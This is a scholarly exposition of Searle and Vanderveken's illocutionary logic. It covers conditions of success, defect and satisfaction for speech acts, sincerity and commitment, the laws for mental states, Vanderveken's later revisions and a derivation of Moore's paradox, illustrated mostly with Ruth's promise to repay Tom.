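The four conditions apply to elementary acts of the form F(P). Searle and Vanderveken define success for complex acts step by step from the success of their parts (pp. 76–78). The simplest case is a conjunction. If Ruth says "I apologise for the delay and I promise to repay you on Friday", her act succeeds exactly when both the apology and the promise succeed.

Defining success for declining and conditional acts requires the notion of compatible contexts. Two contexts are compatible when a speaker could perform, in a single context, all the acts performed in either of them. Ruth succeeds in declining to promise when she expresses the act of declining and there is no compatible context in which she makes the promise.

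Suppose she says instead, "If my wages arrive, I promise to repay you on Friday." She performs this conditional act when she expresses it intending to perform it and, in every compatible context where her wages arrive, she makes the promise. If the wages arrive, she is bound as though she had promised outright, but if they don't, she has performed the conditional act without promising anything. Searle and Vanderveken treat offers the same way, as promises conditional on the hearer's acceptance.

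The speaker must express the conditional act in order to perform it. If it were enough that either the condition is false or she makes the promise, every speaker would automatically have performed every conditional act with an impossible condition, including people who had never heard of Tom (p. 78).

Ruth could also put the condition into the content by saying, "I promise that if my wages arrive, I will repay you on Friday." She then makes an unconditional promise on Monday, whatever happens to her wages. If they never arrive, the content is true, at least on the standard logical reading of "if", and she has kept the promise without paying anything.

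### Satisfaction

A successful and non-defective promise can still be broken. Searle and Vanderveken define satisfaction separately, saying that an act F(P) is satisfied in a context *i* if and only if P is true in the world of *i* (p. 120). An assertion is satisfied if it is true, a promise if the speaker keeps it and an order if the hearer obeys it. Vanderveken describes satisfaction as a generalisation of truth that covers every force, and adds that advice is satisfied when the hearer follows it and a question when it gets an answer.

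Mental states also have something like conditions of satisfaction, but they don't have conditions of success. In a 1993 review of *Meaning and Speech Acts*, Vanderveken's two-volume sequel to the 1985 book, Kronfeld remarks that a belief may be true or false, but nobody can fail to have a wish in the way that an officer can fail to issue a command. The theory needs a separate notion of success because speech acts are actions, and people can try to perform an action and fail.

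Ruth performs two acts with one sentence, and success guarantees satisfaction for only one of them. Searle and Vanderveken hold that a speaker who says "I promise" declares that she is promising, and promises by making that declaration (p. 3). The content of the declaration is that Ruth promises, so the declaration is satisfied as soon as it succeeds. The content of the promise is that she repays Tom on Friday, so the promise is satisfied only if she repays him then.

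### One promise, varied

The following table applies the definitions to Ruth's promise and to several variations on it.

| Case | Success | Defect | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case: Ruth can repay Tom, intends to, and does | Success | None | Yes |
| Insincere but kept: she does not intend to repay him, but thinks better of it and pays on Friday | Success | She lacks the intention | Yes |
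| Sincere but broken: she can repay him and intends to, but spends the money on Thursday | Success | None | No |
| Beyond her means: she intends to repay him, but has no money and no way to get any | Success | She is unable to repay | No |
| About the past: she has lost track of the date, and the Friday she names has already gone by without a payment | Failure | Does not apply | No |
| Never made: she says nothing about repaying him, but pays on Friday | Neither | Does not apply | Yes |

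Whether an act is defective depends on the conditions at the moment of the utterance. If Ruth makes a sincere promise on Monday but breaks it, her fault is what she did on Thursday, not making the promise. If she promises insincerely, she is at fault on Monday even if she keeps the promise and Tom gets his money. Whether she paid is therefore the wrong test of her sincerity in both cases.

In the case about the past, Ruth thinks it is Thursday the 11th when it is really Saturday the 13th, and promises to repay Tom on Friday the 12th. She tries to promise, but what she promises does not meet the content condition. Tom could fairly say that she has committed herself to repaying him soon, but that would be a promise with different content. If she said "I promise I repaid you last Friday", meaning only to insist that she did, she would not be trying to promise, so the promise would have value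 3.

If Ruth is penniless, she can't repay Tom, but the formal theory doesn't count her promise as defective. In their informal discussion, Searle and Vanderveken require that the speaker can do what she promises. Their formal version of this condition (p. 113) requires only that P is physically possible, which means that P is true in at least one world that breaks none of the actual world's laws of nature (pp. 30, 34). Ruth's promise meets this condition because she could find 200 euros in the street without breaking any law of nature. A better condition would also hold some of Ruth's circumstances fixed, though it is hard to say which ones. If it held all of them fixed, including what she will do with her money, she would count as able to keep only the promises she was going to keep anyway.

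The last row of the table also looks wrong. Ruth never promised to repay Tom, but because P is true, the definition on page 120 implies that her promise is satisfied. One could avoid this by saying that only successful acts can be satisfied. Vanderveken (2007) takes this view of promises in *Principes de pragmatique formelle du discours*, where he says that one can keep only a promise that one has made. He also acknowledges that he and Searle did not analyse conditions of satisfaction in detail in 1985.

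He adds a requirement for acts with the world-to-word direction of fit, in which someone is supposed to make the world match the words. A hearer obeys an order only if he does what was ordered at least partly because of the order. A soldier who opens a window both because the room is hot and because an officer told him to has obeyed.

This seems right for orders, because obeying an order means acting on it. It is less convincing for promises. Suppose Ruth forgets the promise she made on Monday and repays Tom on Friday only because his sister shames her into it. On Vanderveken's account, she has not kept her promise. But Tom can hardly complain that she broke it, and many people would say that she kept it without meaning to.

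### Authority, evidence and ability

According to the four conditions, a speaker only has to presuppose that the preparatory conditions hold in order to succeed. Yet Searle and Vanderveken say that an excommunication fails completely if the speaker lacks the institutional power to excommunicate, while a statement made on hopelessly insufficient evidence is defective but still succeeds (p. 13). Power and evidence are both preparatory conditions, but only the lack of power prevents the act. Searle and Vanderveken acknowledge on page 23 that a speaker can succeed without some preparatory conditions but not without others, though they do not give a rule there for telling which are which.

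Searle and Vanderveken's definitions imply that a declaration fails if the speaker lacks the power to make it. To achieve the declarative point on a proposition P is to make P the case by the utterance. An impostor who says "I excommunicate you" does not remove anyone from the Church, so he does not achieve the point, and the act fails even though he presupposes that he has the power.

The formal version of the power condition implies that a speaker who makes a successful declaration always has the power it presupposes. Let Q be the proposition that is true in any world where the speaker, with the hearer, time and place unchanged, achieves the declarative point on P. The preparatory condition is that Q is physically possible (p. 113). If the speaker achieves the point, Q is true in the actual world, and whatever is actually true is physically possible.

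This suggests that a preparatory condition is necessary for success if nobody could achieve the point in the required mode when the condition is false. Otherwise, its falsity only makes the act defective. Ruth can put herself under an obligation to pay money she can't get, so inability is a defect in a promise. A person can represent something as a fact without any evidence for it, so lack of evidence is a defect in an assertion. Testimony has a condition of each kind. Someone who shouts from the public gallery does not testify, because he is not speaking as a witness. A perjurer who has taken the oath does testify, though defectively, even if he was in another city at the time of the crime.

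It is unclear how the rule applies to orders. To order, a speaker must try to get the hearer to act "by invoking his position of authority or power" (p. 41). Suppose a private tries to order a colonel to do something. If a speaker can invoke only a position he really has, the private fails to give an order. If a speaker can invoke a position he merely claims to have, the private succeeds, but the order is defective. Searle and Vanderveken seem to favour failure. They say that a successful command requires the speaker to be in a position of authority (pp. 15–16) and that an attempt to give an order may succeed or fail depending on the relation between speaker and hearer (p. 28). But in 2007 Vanderveken advises speakers to request rather than order when everything depends on the hearer's goodwill, because otherwise the directive will be defective.

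The private's attempt to order the colonel seems better classed as a failure, because it gives the colonel nothing to disobey. Either way, the verdict depends on what "invoke" means, not on which conditions are listed as preparatory.

### How strong the speaker's state has to be

Searle and Vanderveken first define non-defective performance informally, on page 22, saying that the speaker "expresses and possesses" the mental state with the strength characteristic of the force. In their example, a speaker who gives a command has to express and actually have a desire of medium strength. Under the formal definition on page 78, the speaker must still express the state with strength η(F), but she only has to possess a state of the right type, whatever its strength.

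The two definitions give different results when a speaker exaggerates. Suppose Ruth begs Tom for another week to pay, which expresses a strong desire, but she only mildly prefers to have the extra time. Her plea is not defective by the formal definition, since she does want the week, but it is defective by the informal one because she doesn't want it as strongly as her plea expresses. The informal definition is better here, since Tom would feel that Ruth had been insincere if he found out how little the week mattered to her.

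But the informal definition also has an awkward result if it requires exactly the characteristic strength. Someone who desperately needs help may ask for it calmly, making an ordinary request that expresses a desire of only medium strength. It would be odd to call the request defective because he wants the help more than he shows. The natural repair is to require a state at least as strong as the one the speaker expresses. Searle and Vanderveken already let a higher strength of the illocutionary point include every lower one.

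Searle and Vanderveken could not have written this repair in their own notation. It has symbols for the proposition that a person believes, intends or desires something at a given time, but no way to show how strongly (p. 35). Adding strength to the notation would also require a common scale for the desires people express and the desires they have. This may be why the formal definition leaves strength out, though Searle and Vanderveken do not comment on the difference.

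### The charge against Austin

Searle and Vanderveken divide acts into unsuccessful, defective and non-defective, and present this division as an improvement on Austin. They say on page 13 that his distinction between felicitous and infelicitous acts fails to separate successful but defective acts from unsuccessful ones. Vanderveken made a weaker criticism in 2007, saying that Austin had not separated them clearly.

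Austin did use "infelicity" both for acts that are not performed and for acts that are performed but flawed, so the complaint is fair about that word. It is not fair about his theory, which separates the two as misfires and abuses. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, a reference article on his book, even describes an abuse as "successful but defective", which is Searle and Vanderveken's phrase.

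The two schemes differ in how they treat unsuitable circumstances and failure to follow through. Austin classed unsuitable people and circumstances as a source of misfires. Searle and Vanderveken hold that unsuitable circumstances can make an act defective without preventing it, as when Ruth promises money that she does not have. Austin also counted failing to follow through as an abuse, alongside insincerity. For Searle and Vanderveken, a sincere promise that the speaker later breaks is not defective, but it is not satisfied. This second change is a clear improvement because it separates defects in the promise from the speaker's later failure to keep it.

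Vanderveken's later terminology weakens the complaint further. In his 2007 paper, he says that an act has felicity when it is successful, non-defective and satisfied. An act that lacks felicity may have failed, been defective, or merely had a content that turned out false. This use of the word is wider than Austin's.

### Vanderveken's part and his later revisions

The theory of speech acts behind these definitions is largely Searle's, and so is the terminology of success and defect, which the book takes from his *Speech Acts* (p. 13). A footnote on page 20 of the book credits the definitions themselves to Vanderveken's *Illocutionary logic and self-defeating speech acts* (1980), and another on page 37 credits the formal treatment of forces to a further paper of his. Kronfeld says that the formal work in the 1985 book is entirely Vanderveken's.

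Vanderveken kept revising the conditions of success. In the 2007 paper, the speaker still has to achieve the point in the right mode, express a suitable content, make the required presuppositions and express the required attitudes. But he now uses a single degree of strength, which applies to the attitudes, so he no longer separately requires her to achieve the point with a certain strength. A speaker can still succeed while presupposing something false or expressing an attitude she lacks, but the act is then defective, as before.

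In *Formal Ontology, Propositional Identity and Truth*, Vanderveken (2005) also replaced the three success values on page 79 with two, success and "insuccess". Insuccess covers every case in which the speaker does not perform the act, including failure, where she attempts it. This simplifies the logic, because success values now work like truth values. It loses nothing as long as the theory can still represent whether the speaker made an attempt.

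Attempts accordingly became more important in the later papers, where a speaker succeeds when she makes the right attempt in the right context. A priest fails to baptise a baby if he gets the name wrong or picks up the wrong baby. An utterance has meaning because the speaker is attempting an illocutionary act, whether or not she succeeds, so on this view the impostor who says "I excommunicate you" means something by it. Vanderveken also holds that anyone who tries to make an attempt has made one, so attempts cannot fail. He traces speech acts back to attempts to move parts of the body. He could therefore say that someone who has lost her voice, and produces no words when she tries to speak, has still made an attempt of that kind.

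Vanderveken also later changed how the theory treats the future. In the 1985 book, different possible futures belong to different worlds, and a proposition about Friday is timelessly true or false in each. He later adopted a branching conception of time, on which a single moment can have many possible continuations. Monday has continuations in which Ruth repays Tom and others in which she doesn't. Her promise is satisfied only if she repays him in the continuation that actually comes about, even though nothing on Monday settles which one that will be. This fits the ordinary thought that Ruth is free to keep her promise or break it. It also helps a little with the problem of ability, because all the continuations share the same past and present, including her empty purse. The help is limited because the continuations still include some in which she finds the money in the street.

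Vanderveken's last major change was to define weak commitment, which the book had taken as primitive. A speaker is weakly committed to an act when what she has done binds her to it, although she has not openly performed it. For example, someone who agrees to help everybody is weakly committed to agreeing to help Tom, even if she never mentions him. Under the new definition, a speaker is weakly committed to an act if she can perform it at every moment compatible with the moment when she speaks. Two moments are compatible for an agent if she could do everything she does at one together with everything she does at the other.

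This replaces an unexplained notion with a defined one, but it fits badly with his claim in the same passage that whoever attempts an act is weakly committed to it. Every moment is compatible with itself, so weak commitment to an act requires that the speaker can perform it at the moment she speaks. The impostor attempts to excommunicate someone but can't, so either he is not weakly committed to the excommunication, or "can" has a looser sense here, in which he could have done it if he had been a bishop.

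## The sincerity condition: expressing a mental state and having it

To succeed in performing an act, a speaker must express certain mental states, but she must also have them to perform the act without defect. Searle and Vanderveken describe a third relation to a mental state, which is being committed to having it (p. 19). A speaker takes on this commitment by expressing the state, even if she does not have it.

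Suppose Tom asks Ruth whether she has posted his letter, and she answers "It's in the post", although she thinks it is still in her bag. She expresses the belief that the letter is in the post, because she asserts that it is, but she doesn't have that belief. She is still committed to having it, so if Tom finds out what she really thought, she can't defend herself by saying she never claimed to believe it.

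Searle and Vanderveken say little about what being committed to a belief involves, but they do say that it commits one to the truth of the proposition that one has the belief (p. 91). Ruth is therefore committed to two propositions, that the letter is in the post and that she believes it is. If her brother found the letter in her bag and posted it that morning, the first is true but the second is still false, so Ruth cannot clear herself of insincerity by pointing out that the letter arrived.

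A person can also have a belief without expressing it, as Tom does if he suspects that Ruth is lying and keeps quiet. And a speaker can be committed to a belief that she has neither expressed nor formed. In the book's example, someone who expresses the belief that P and the belief that if P then Q is committed to believing that Q.

An insincere statement, or lie, is defined on page 18 as one whose speaker does not believe what he says. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of lying. A tour guide who recites dates from a card without caring whether they are right neither believes what he says nor thinks it false, and many people would hesitate to call him a liar. The broad definition is harmless here, since the guide lacks the beliefs that his statements express.

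"Express" has a second sense, in which a speaker expresses a proposition. If Ruth asks "Is your letter in the post?", she expresses the proposition that the letter is in the post, but not the belief that it is. Only the expression of mental states matters for sincerity.

### Which states an act expresses

Searle and Vanderveken treat a mental state as a type *m* together with a content P, and write it *m*(P). Bel(P) is the belief that P, Des(P) the desire that P, and Int(P) the intention that P. The function Ψ represents the sincerity condition of a force. It gives the set {Bel(P)} for an assertion, {Int(P)} for a promise and {Des(P)} for an order (pp. 44–45).

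Anyone who asserts that Tom's letter is in the post expresses the same belief. With declarations, the belief expressed depends more on the context. A chairman who adjourns a meeting expresses the belief that he is, at that moment, bringing the adjournment about (p. 113). If his deputy adjourned the meeting instead, she would express the belief that she was bringing it about.

Some acts express several mental states, so a speaker can be partly sincere. A customer who complains that his soup is cold expresses both a belief that it is cold and dissatisfaction about it. If he believes the soup is cold but doesn't mind, and complains in the hope of a free dessert, he has only the belief. His complaint is defective, just as it would be if he had neither state.

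### Strong and weak commitment

One act strongly commits a speaker to another if she cannot perform the first without performing the second. Complaining that the soup is cold strongly commits a customer to asserting that it is cold, because a complaint is a kind of assertion. Someone who asserts that P and Q also asserts that Q.

In weak commitment, the speaker does not perform the second act. Suppose she asserts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. She is committed to the assertion that Socrates is mortal, although she has not made it. She has not even expressed the proposition that Socrates is mortal, or the belief that he is (p. 24). (When Searle and Vanderveken repeat the example lower on the same page, they accidentally exchange the conclusion with the second premise.)

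A speaker is strongly or weakly committed to an act F(P) when four conditions hold. She achieves or is committed to its point, she is committed to its preparatory conditions and to the presuppositions of its content, she is committed to having the mental states it expresses, and F allows P as its content. So the speaker in the example is also committed to believing that Socrates is mortal.

The distinction between strong and weak commitment also applies to mental states (pp. 102–103). One state strongly commits a person to another if nobody could have the first without the second. The belief that P and Q strongly commits Tom to the belief that Q, and we can say that the first belief contains the second. A person can be weakly committed to a state without having it. Tom may believe that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, but not have concluded that Socrates is mortal. He is then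 committed to that belief without holding it.

Facts a person doesn't know do not add to these commitments. Suppose Tom believes that Ruth is in the library and, unknown to him, the library is on fire. His belief can be true only if Ruth is in a burning building, but he is not committed to believing that she is. He would have that commitment if he also believed that the library was on fire.

The formal definition of weak commitment between states, on page 109, is circular. Searle and Vanderveken say that one set of states commits a speaker to another if she cannot express the first without being committed to having the second. They then say that a speaker is committed to having a state if she expresses states that commit her to it. The definition also covers only states that a speaker expresses, so it does not apply to Tom if he keeps his beliefs about Socrates to himself, although the informal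 discussion six pages earlier covers that case.

Vanderveken (2017) avoids both problems in *On the Intentionality and Imperfect but Minimal Rationality of Human Speakers*, with a later definition modelled on his definition of weak commitment to acts. A person is weakly committed to an attitude if she could have it at every moment compatible with the present one, where compatibility now concerns her attitudes at the two moments. Roughly, nothing she could add to her present attitudes would rule it out. If Tom believes the two premises about Socrates, he cannot add the belief that Socrates is immortal, so nothing he can add rules out believing that Socrates is mortal. But if he has no opinion about tomorrow's weather, he could come to believe that it will be dry, which would rule out believing that it will rain. He is therefore not committed to believing that it will rain.

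### Expressing what a state contains

In the 1985 book, strong commitment determines which other states a speaker expresses. By the postulate of inclusion (p. 109), a speaker who expresses a state also expresses every state it contains. Nobody can regret something without believing that it happened, so if Tom says "I'm sorry I broke your cup", he expresses the belief that he broke it as well as regret. Searle and Vanderveken put square brackets around a set of states to mean the set together with every state its members contain.

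Tom's apology can be insincere in two ways. If he broke the cup and doesn't care, he believes he broke it but doesn't regret it. If he is sure the cat broke it and apologises to keep the peace, he has neither the belief nor the regret.

The postulate does not cover weak commitment. A speaker who asserts the two premises about Socrates expresses a belief in each, but not the belief that Socrates is mortal. This seems right, since otherwise every speaker would express beliefs in remote consequences of her words that had never occurred to her.

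The postulate also implies that the contained state always has the same strength as the state that contains it, which is less plausible. A driver may bitterly regret hitting a dog while being only fairly sure that he hit one. By the postulate, if he expresses strong regret, he expresses an equally strong belief that he hit a dog. Searle and Vanderveken give no reason why the two strengths should match.

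Searle and Vanderveken hold that a promise expresses more than an intention, because anyone who intends to do something must believe that she can do it. They also say that a speaker cannot sincerely commit herself to an action unless she believes she will carry it out (pp. 91–92). This second requirement is more doubtful. A smoker who has failed to give up five times may promise her daughter to stop, and fully intend to, while thinking it more likely than not that she will fail again. Her promise may be rash, but it isn't obviously insincere.

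### Only possible states

Under the postulate of possible sincerity (p. 108), a speaker can express a set of mental states in a context only if there is a possible world in which she has all of them at that time. She can therefore be insincere only about states that she could have had. Ruth's lie meets this condition because there are possible worlds in which she believes that the letter is in the post.

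Searle and Vanderveken hold that nobody can believe a proposition of the form P & ~P, such as "It is raining and it is not raining", so nobody can express such a belief. Since a successful assertion has to express a belief in its content, nobody can succeed in asserting a contradiction of this form. The same reasoning applies to a promise both to go and not to go.

Some philosophers, called dialetheists, think that a few contradictions are true, and they write books defending them. The postulate implies that they do not assert their own thesis. This is hard to accept, because their opponents seem to know what they are asserting. One could keep the postulate and say that contradictory beliefs are possible, but then it would exclude much less.

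### The laws for belief, desire and intention

Applying either postulate requires knowing which states contain others and which combinations are possible. Searle and Vanderveken say this calls for a separate logic of mental states, which they do not try to develop. Instead, they propose five laws as hypotheses (pp. 102–105) and later adopt them in the formal theory. In each row of the table, *m* stands for one type of state.

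| Law | Applies to | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| *m*(P) and *m*(Q) commit a person to *m*(P & Q) | Belief, desire, intention | Strong |
| *m*(P & Q) commits a person to *m*(P) and to *m*(Q) | Belief, desire, intention | Strong |
| If *m*(P₁) and *m*(P₂) each commit a person to *m*(Q), so does *m*(P₁ or P₂) | Belief, desire, intention | Strong or weak, as in the two cases |
| Nobody has *m*(P & ~P) | Belief, intention | Does not apply |
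| *m*(P) and *m*(if P then Q) commit a person to *m*(Q) | Belief, desire, intention | Weak |

The third law is the least familiar. Suppose Tom believes that Ruth is either in Paris with her sister or in Rome with her sister. He could not believe either alternative without believing that she is with her sister. By the third law, his belief in the disjunction also contains the belief that she is with her sister.

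The second law seems to fail for some desires. If Bill wants to die and go to heaven, it doesn't follow that he wants to die. Searle and Vanderveken reply that the report of Bill's desire contains a hidden condition, since he wants to die only if he goes to heaven.

They could defend the first law in the same way. A diner may want the soup and want the curry without wanting both, presumably because she wants each on condition that she doesn't have the other. Each reply is reasonable on its own. But if a theorist can answer any counterexample by supplying a hidden condition, we cannot use ordinary reports of what people want to test whether the laws are true.

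The first law has a worse problem with belief. Suppose a historian has written a book of a thousand statements. She believes each of them, but she knows that long books contain mistakes, so she also believes that at least one of the thousand is false. Applied repeatedly, the first law implies that she believes the conjunction of all thousand statements. Her belief that at least one is false is a belief in the negation of that conjunction. Applied once more, the first law implies that she believes a proposition of the form P & ~P, but according to the fourth law, nobody believes such a proposition.

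So the laws together imply that no historian is ever in this position, although any modest and careful historian seems to be. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. A common response is to reject the first law, because small doubts about each statement can add up to a large doubt about the whole book. Searle and Vanderveken allow beliefs of different strengths, but they have no rule that lowers a belief's strength as its content grows.

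### Conflicting desires and conflicting intentions

The fourth law covers belief and intention but leaves out desire. In the book's example, a person has one set of reasons for wanting to be in Berkeley all day on Wednesday and another for wanting not to be there all day. She can have both desires while knowing she can't satisfy both. By the first law, she then also desires to be and not to be in Berkeley all day. Searle and Vanderveken accept this because they think it is clear anyway that people can desire what they know to be impossible.

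Searle and Vanderveken explain the difference between belief and desire by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to represent how things are, and things cannot be both a certain way and not that way, whereas a desire only represents how someone would like things to be.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because intentions have the same direction of fit as desires but, unlike desires, must not contradict each other. Searle and Vanderveken's explanation is that intending to do something involves believing that one can do it. To intend to be in Berkeley all day on Wednesday, a person must believe that she can be. If she knowingly intended both to be there and not to be there, she would have to believe that she could do both, and she knows that she can't. She can still want both, but when she decides what to do on Wednesday, she has to give one of them up.

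Another feature of desire limits the consequences of such a conflict. In ordinary logic, anyone who accepts both P and ~P can derive any proposition Q. The first step is to infer "~P or Q" from ~P, and the second is to infer Q from that and P. If desires worked the same way, a person with conflicting desires about Berkeley would be committed to wanting everything, including her own death. Searle and Vanderveken block the first step, because they deny that a desire that P always commits a person to a desire that P or Q (pp. 89–90). They make this point about what a speaker can direct a hearer to do, but their tolerance of conflicting desires also requires it.

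Searle and Vanderveken state the fourth law more strongly than their argument supports. Under the formal law, nobody in any possible world believes or intends a contradiction. Their argument is that a *rational* person does not *knowingly* hold such beliefs. They grant that people often believe both P and Q without realising that the two are inconsistent. Their argument is also compatible with someone being irrational enough to believe an open contradiction, which the law rules out.

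### From states to acts

These laws affect speech acts through a further postulate (pp. 88–90). Suppose a speaker achieves a point on P, and Q is true in every possible world in which P is true. She achieves the same point on Q only if Q is a suitable content for that point and the mental state she expresses about P strongly commits her to the corresponding state about Q.

Whether giving one order includes giving another can depend on whether the first desire contains the second. If Ruth tells an assistant to lock the door and close the window, she tells him to lock the door, because a desire for both things contains a desire for each. If she tells him to post a letter and he obeys, it follows that he will post it or burn it. But she has not told him to post it or burn it, since she may have no desire for him to burn it.

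Contradictory orders show the limits of this dependence. Since people can have contradictory desires, the sincerity condition of an order does not prevent Ruth from ordering the assistant both to stay and to leave. Searle and Vanderveken rule this out with a separate postulate about the directive point (p. 92). A directive is an attempt to get someone to act, and a speaker cannot coherently try to get someone to do what she knows is impossible.

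### Why an act and a state share conditions of satisfaction

Ruth's assertion that the letter is in the post is true exactly when the belief it expresses is true. If she promises to repay Tom, she keeps her promise by carrying out the intention it expresses. The logic of speech acts uses such pairings but does not explain them. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle tries to explain them by deriving the meaning of speech from the mind.

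Searle holds that mental states are about things in their own right, whereas noises and marks on paper are about things only because speakers use them in a certain way. He therefore thinks we can define what a speaker means entirely in terms of non-linguistic mental capacities. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998) summarises the result, speech acts derive their conditions of satisfaction from those of the corresponding mental states.

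Suppose Ruth says "It's raining" to test a microphone. She intends only to produce the sounds. If she says the same words to tell Tom about the weather, she also intends the sounds to be true or false depending on whether it is raining. The belief that it is raining is true or false on the same condition. By intentionally transferring this condition of satisfaction from the belief to her utterance, she makes an assertion and expresses the belief.

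This account refers to both the mental state Ruth expresses and the intention with which she speaks. A liar can lack the state she expresses, but she must intend her words to count as true or false. If Ruth spoke without that intention, for example to test a microphone, she would not be lying. Vanderveken similarly holds that anyone who attempts an illocutionary act intends to perform it and believes that she can. So an insincere assertion requires some mental states, though not the belief it expresses.

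But when Ruth lies, her assertion cannot derive its condition of satisfaction from a belief she holds, because she does not believe that the letter is in the post. The assertion must derive that condition from the type of belief she presents herself as having. Searle's account therefore seems to require that a speaker be capable of such beliefs, but not that she have one every time she makes an assertion. The dissertation *An Analysis of Searle's Theory of the Intentionality of Speech Acts* goes further and denies that the condition can derive from belief at all.

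The satisfaction conditions of a speech act and of the mental state it expresses do not always match exactly. A soldier obeys an order to open a window only if the order is part of his reason for opening it, but an ordinary desire that he open it is satisfied if he opens it for any reason. Vanderveken later removes this mismatch by distinguishing wishes from acts of will. Requests express wishes, which can come true for any reason, while commands express the speaker's will, which is satisfied only if things happen because she wills them.

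Apologies and thanks have no conditions of satisfaction to share with the attitudes they express, because the speaker takes their content for granted. Vanderveken says these attitudes are appropriate or inappropriate instead. Shame, for example, is inappropriate if the person did not do the thing he is ashamed of.

### Minimal rationality

The five laws cover only a few simple inferences. Vanderveken later developed a full logic of attitudes, partly in response to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 logic of belief. In Hintikka's logic, a person believes a proposition if it is true in every possible circumstance compatible with her beliefs.

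This has consequences that Vanderveken considers plainly false. A necessary truth is true in every circumstance, so everybody would believe all necessary truths, including theorems that nobody has proved. People would also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and anyone with a necessarily false belief would believe every proposition. Vanderveken counts it as a necessary truth that whales are mammals, so no possible circumstance is compatible with the old belief that whales are fish. Every proposition is then true in all the compatible circumstances, since there are none. The people who thought that whales were fish would therefore have believed everything, including that whales were not fish.

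The first of Vanderveken's two changes is that a person can believe a proposition only if she has in mind all the concepts it contains. The propositions "Paris is a city" and "Paris is a city and not an erythrocyte" are true in the same circumstances, but Vanderveken points out that one can believe the first without believing the second. Someone who has never heard of erythrocytes (red blood cells), for example, can believe only the first.

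The second change allows for ignorance about what concepts apply to. Oedipus has the concept of his own mother but does not know that she is Jocasta. Vanderveken thinks people have their parents essentially, so he treats it as a necessary truth that she is. He therefore describes Oedipus's ignorance using different ways of assigning things to concepts, which he calls possible denotation assignments. On one assignment, "Oedipus's mother" applies to Jocasta, and on others it applies to some other woman. Every assignment must respect the meanings of words, so the mother is not a man on any of them.

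A person believes P if she has the concepts of P in mind and P is true on every assignment compatible with her beliefs. Vanderveken requires that there always be at least one such assignment. Desire works the same way, but also requires that P could be false as far as she is concerned, because to desire something is to prefer it to an alternative. She can therefore want to drink sake, or want not to, but she cannot want the tautology that she either drinks it or doesn't.

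Compared with Hintikka's logic, this removes three idealisations. People no longer believe every necessary truth or every logical consequence of their beliefs, and a person with a necessarily false belief no longer believes everything. Vanderveken calls such people "minimally rational", a term he takes from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. They can hope that arithmetic is complete, which Gödel proved impossible, but they cannot believe that it is both complete and incomplete. They also recognise every "obvious tautology" (a proposition that is true in every circumstance on every assignment) that they have in mind.

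The label "minimal" understates the requirement, because a tautology that is obvious in this technical sense need not be obvious to anyone. The solution to a sudoku puzzle, for example, follows from the clues and the rules by simple logical steps involving only digits and squares, so any assignment that makes the clues and rules true also makes the solution true. By Vanderveken's definition, a person who has read the clues, understood how the rules apply to each square, and has all the relevant concepts in mind already believes the solution. In reality, she may need an hour to find it, or she may give up.

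Here the later logic is more idealised than the 1985 book. In the book, someone who believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man is only weakly committed to believing that Socrates is mortal. On the later definition he believes it, since the two premises supply all the concepts and no assignment makes them true without the conclusion. The later example of weak commitment therefore involves a missing concept rather than a missed inference. In *Formal semantics for propositional attitudes*, Vanderveken describes someone who believes that every man is mortal but does not have Nebuchadnezzar in mind, and so is weakly committed to believing that Nebuchadnezzar is mortal. Real people often have all the concepts they need and still miss the inference, so the earlier treatment seems better.

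The preface paradox also remains. If each of the historian's thousand statements is true on every assignment compatible with her beliefs, so is their conjunction, and she therefore cannot believe that her book contains a mistake.

Vanderveken changed his mind about conflicting desires. He now holds that nobody can desire an obvious contradiction, so the person in the Berkeley example cannot simply desire to be there and desire not to be. He says a full analysis would include her reasons in the content of each desire (p. 12). She desires to be there for one reason and desires not to be there for another.

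This may not remove the conflict. If she goes to Berkeley for the sake of a seminar, she goes to Berkeley. A desire to go there for that reason would therefore seem to contain a desire to go there, and the desire to stay away would contain a desire not to go. Vanderveken needs a way to include the reason without this result, and he does not give one in that passage. The 1985 account was simpler and allowed for conflicting desires, which seem to be common.

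Vanderveken's formal semantics also idealises people's knowledge of their own minds. It assumes that nobody can have a belief without believing that she has it, although people can have desires that they do not desire to have. But a manager might honestly deny believing that older workers are less capable, yet reject every older applicant and always find a reason. It is natural to say that he has the belief and doesn't know it. Vanderveken allows for unconscious beliefs, so he could reply that the manager also unconsciously believes that he has it. But the manager's treatment of applicants is evidence only for the first belief, and the only reason to add the second seems to be to save the assumption.

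## Why one cannot assert something and deny believing it

Moore's paradox comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation in 1942 that it would be absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did," even though this could easily be true, since people forget where they have been. The speaker's brother could say it about her without absurdity, and she could say it about herself in the past tense. As Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assertion and Belief*, she could also suppose it for the sake of argument. The absurdity arises only when she asserts it about herself in the present tense.

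Searle and Vanderveken think that other speech acts produce the same absurdity (p. 19). One of their examples is "I promise to come but I do not intend to come". In others, a speaker gives an order and denies wanting the hearer to obey it, or apologises and denies being sorry. They explain these cases the same way they explain Moore's sentence. A speaker who performs one of these acts expresses a mental state, so if she adds that she lacks that state, she both expresses it and denies having it.

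### The derivation

The formal theory makes a stronger claim, that nobody can succeed in performing such an act. Suppose Ruth says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Let P be the proposition that it is raining, and S the proposition that Ruth believes P at the time she speaks. The content of her assertion is then P & ~S. The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppose Ruth succeeds in asserting P & ~S. Anyone who asserts a conjunction asserts both parts (p. 6), so she asserts P and she asserts ~S.
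2. Since she asserts P, she expresses the belief that P (p. 112).
3. A speaker who expresses a mental state does not, in the same context, assert that she lacks it (p. 110). So Ruth does not assert ~S.
4. This contradicts the first step, so Ruth did not succeed in asserting P & ~S.

The first step is a theorem of the theory (pp. 166–167), and it holds because believing a conjunction includes believing each part. The converse is also a theorem, so it makes no difference whether Ruth asserts the conjunction or asserts each part separately.

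The third step is a postulate that Searle and Vanderveken call the non-deniability of the sincerity conditions. It concerns only the speaker's own state at the time of the utterance, so Tom can say "It is raining and Ruth doesn't believe it", and Ruth can say "It was raining an hour ago and I didn't believe it then".

"I promise to come but I do not intend to come" combines a promise with an assertion. Either act could succeed alone, but by the same postulate they cannot both succeed in one context, so the whole utterance must fail. Searle and Vanderveken call two such acts relatively incompatible (p. 79).

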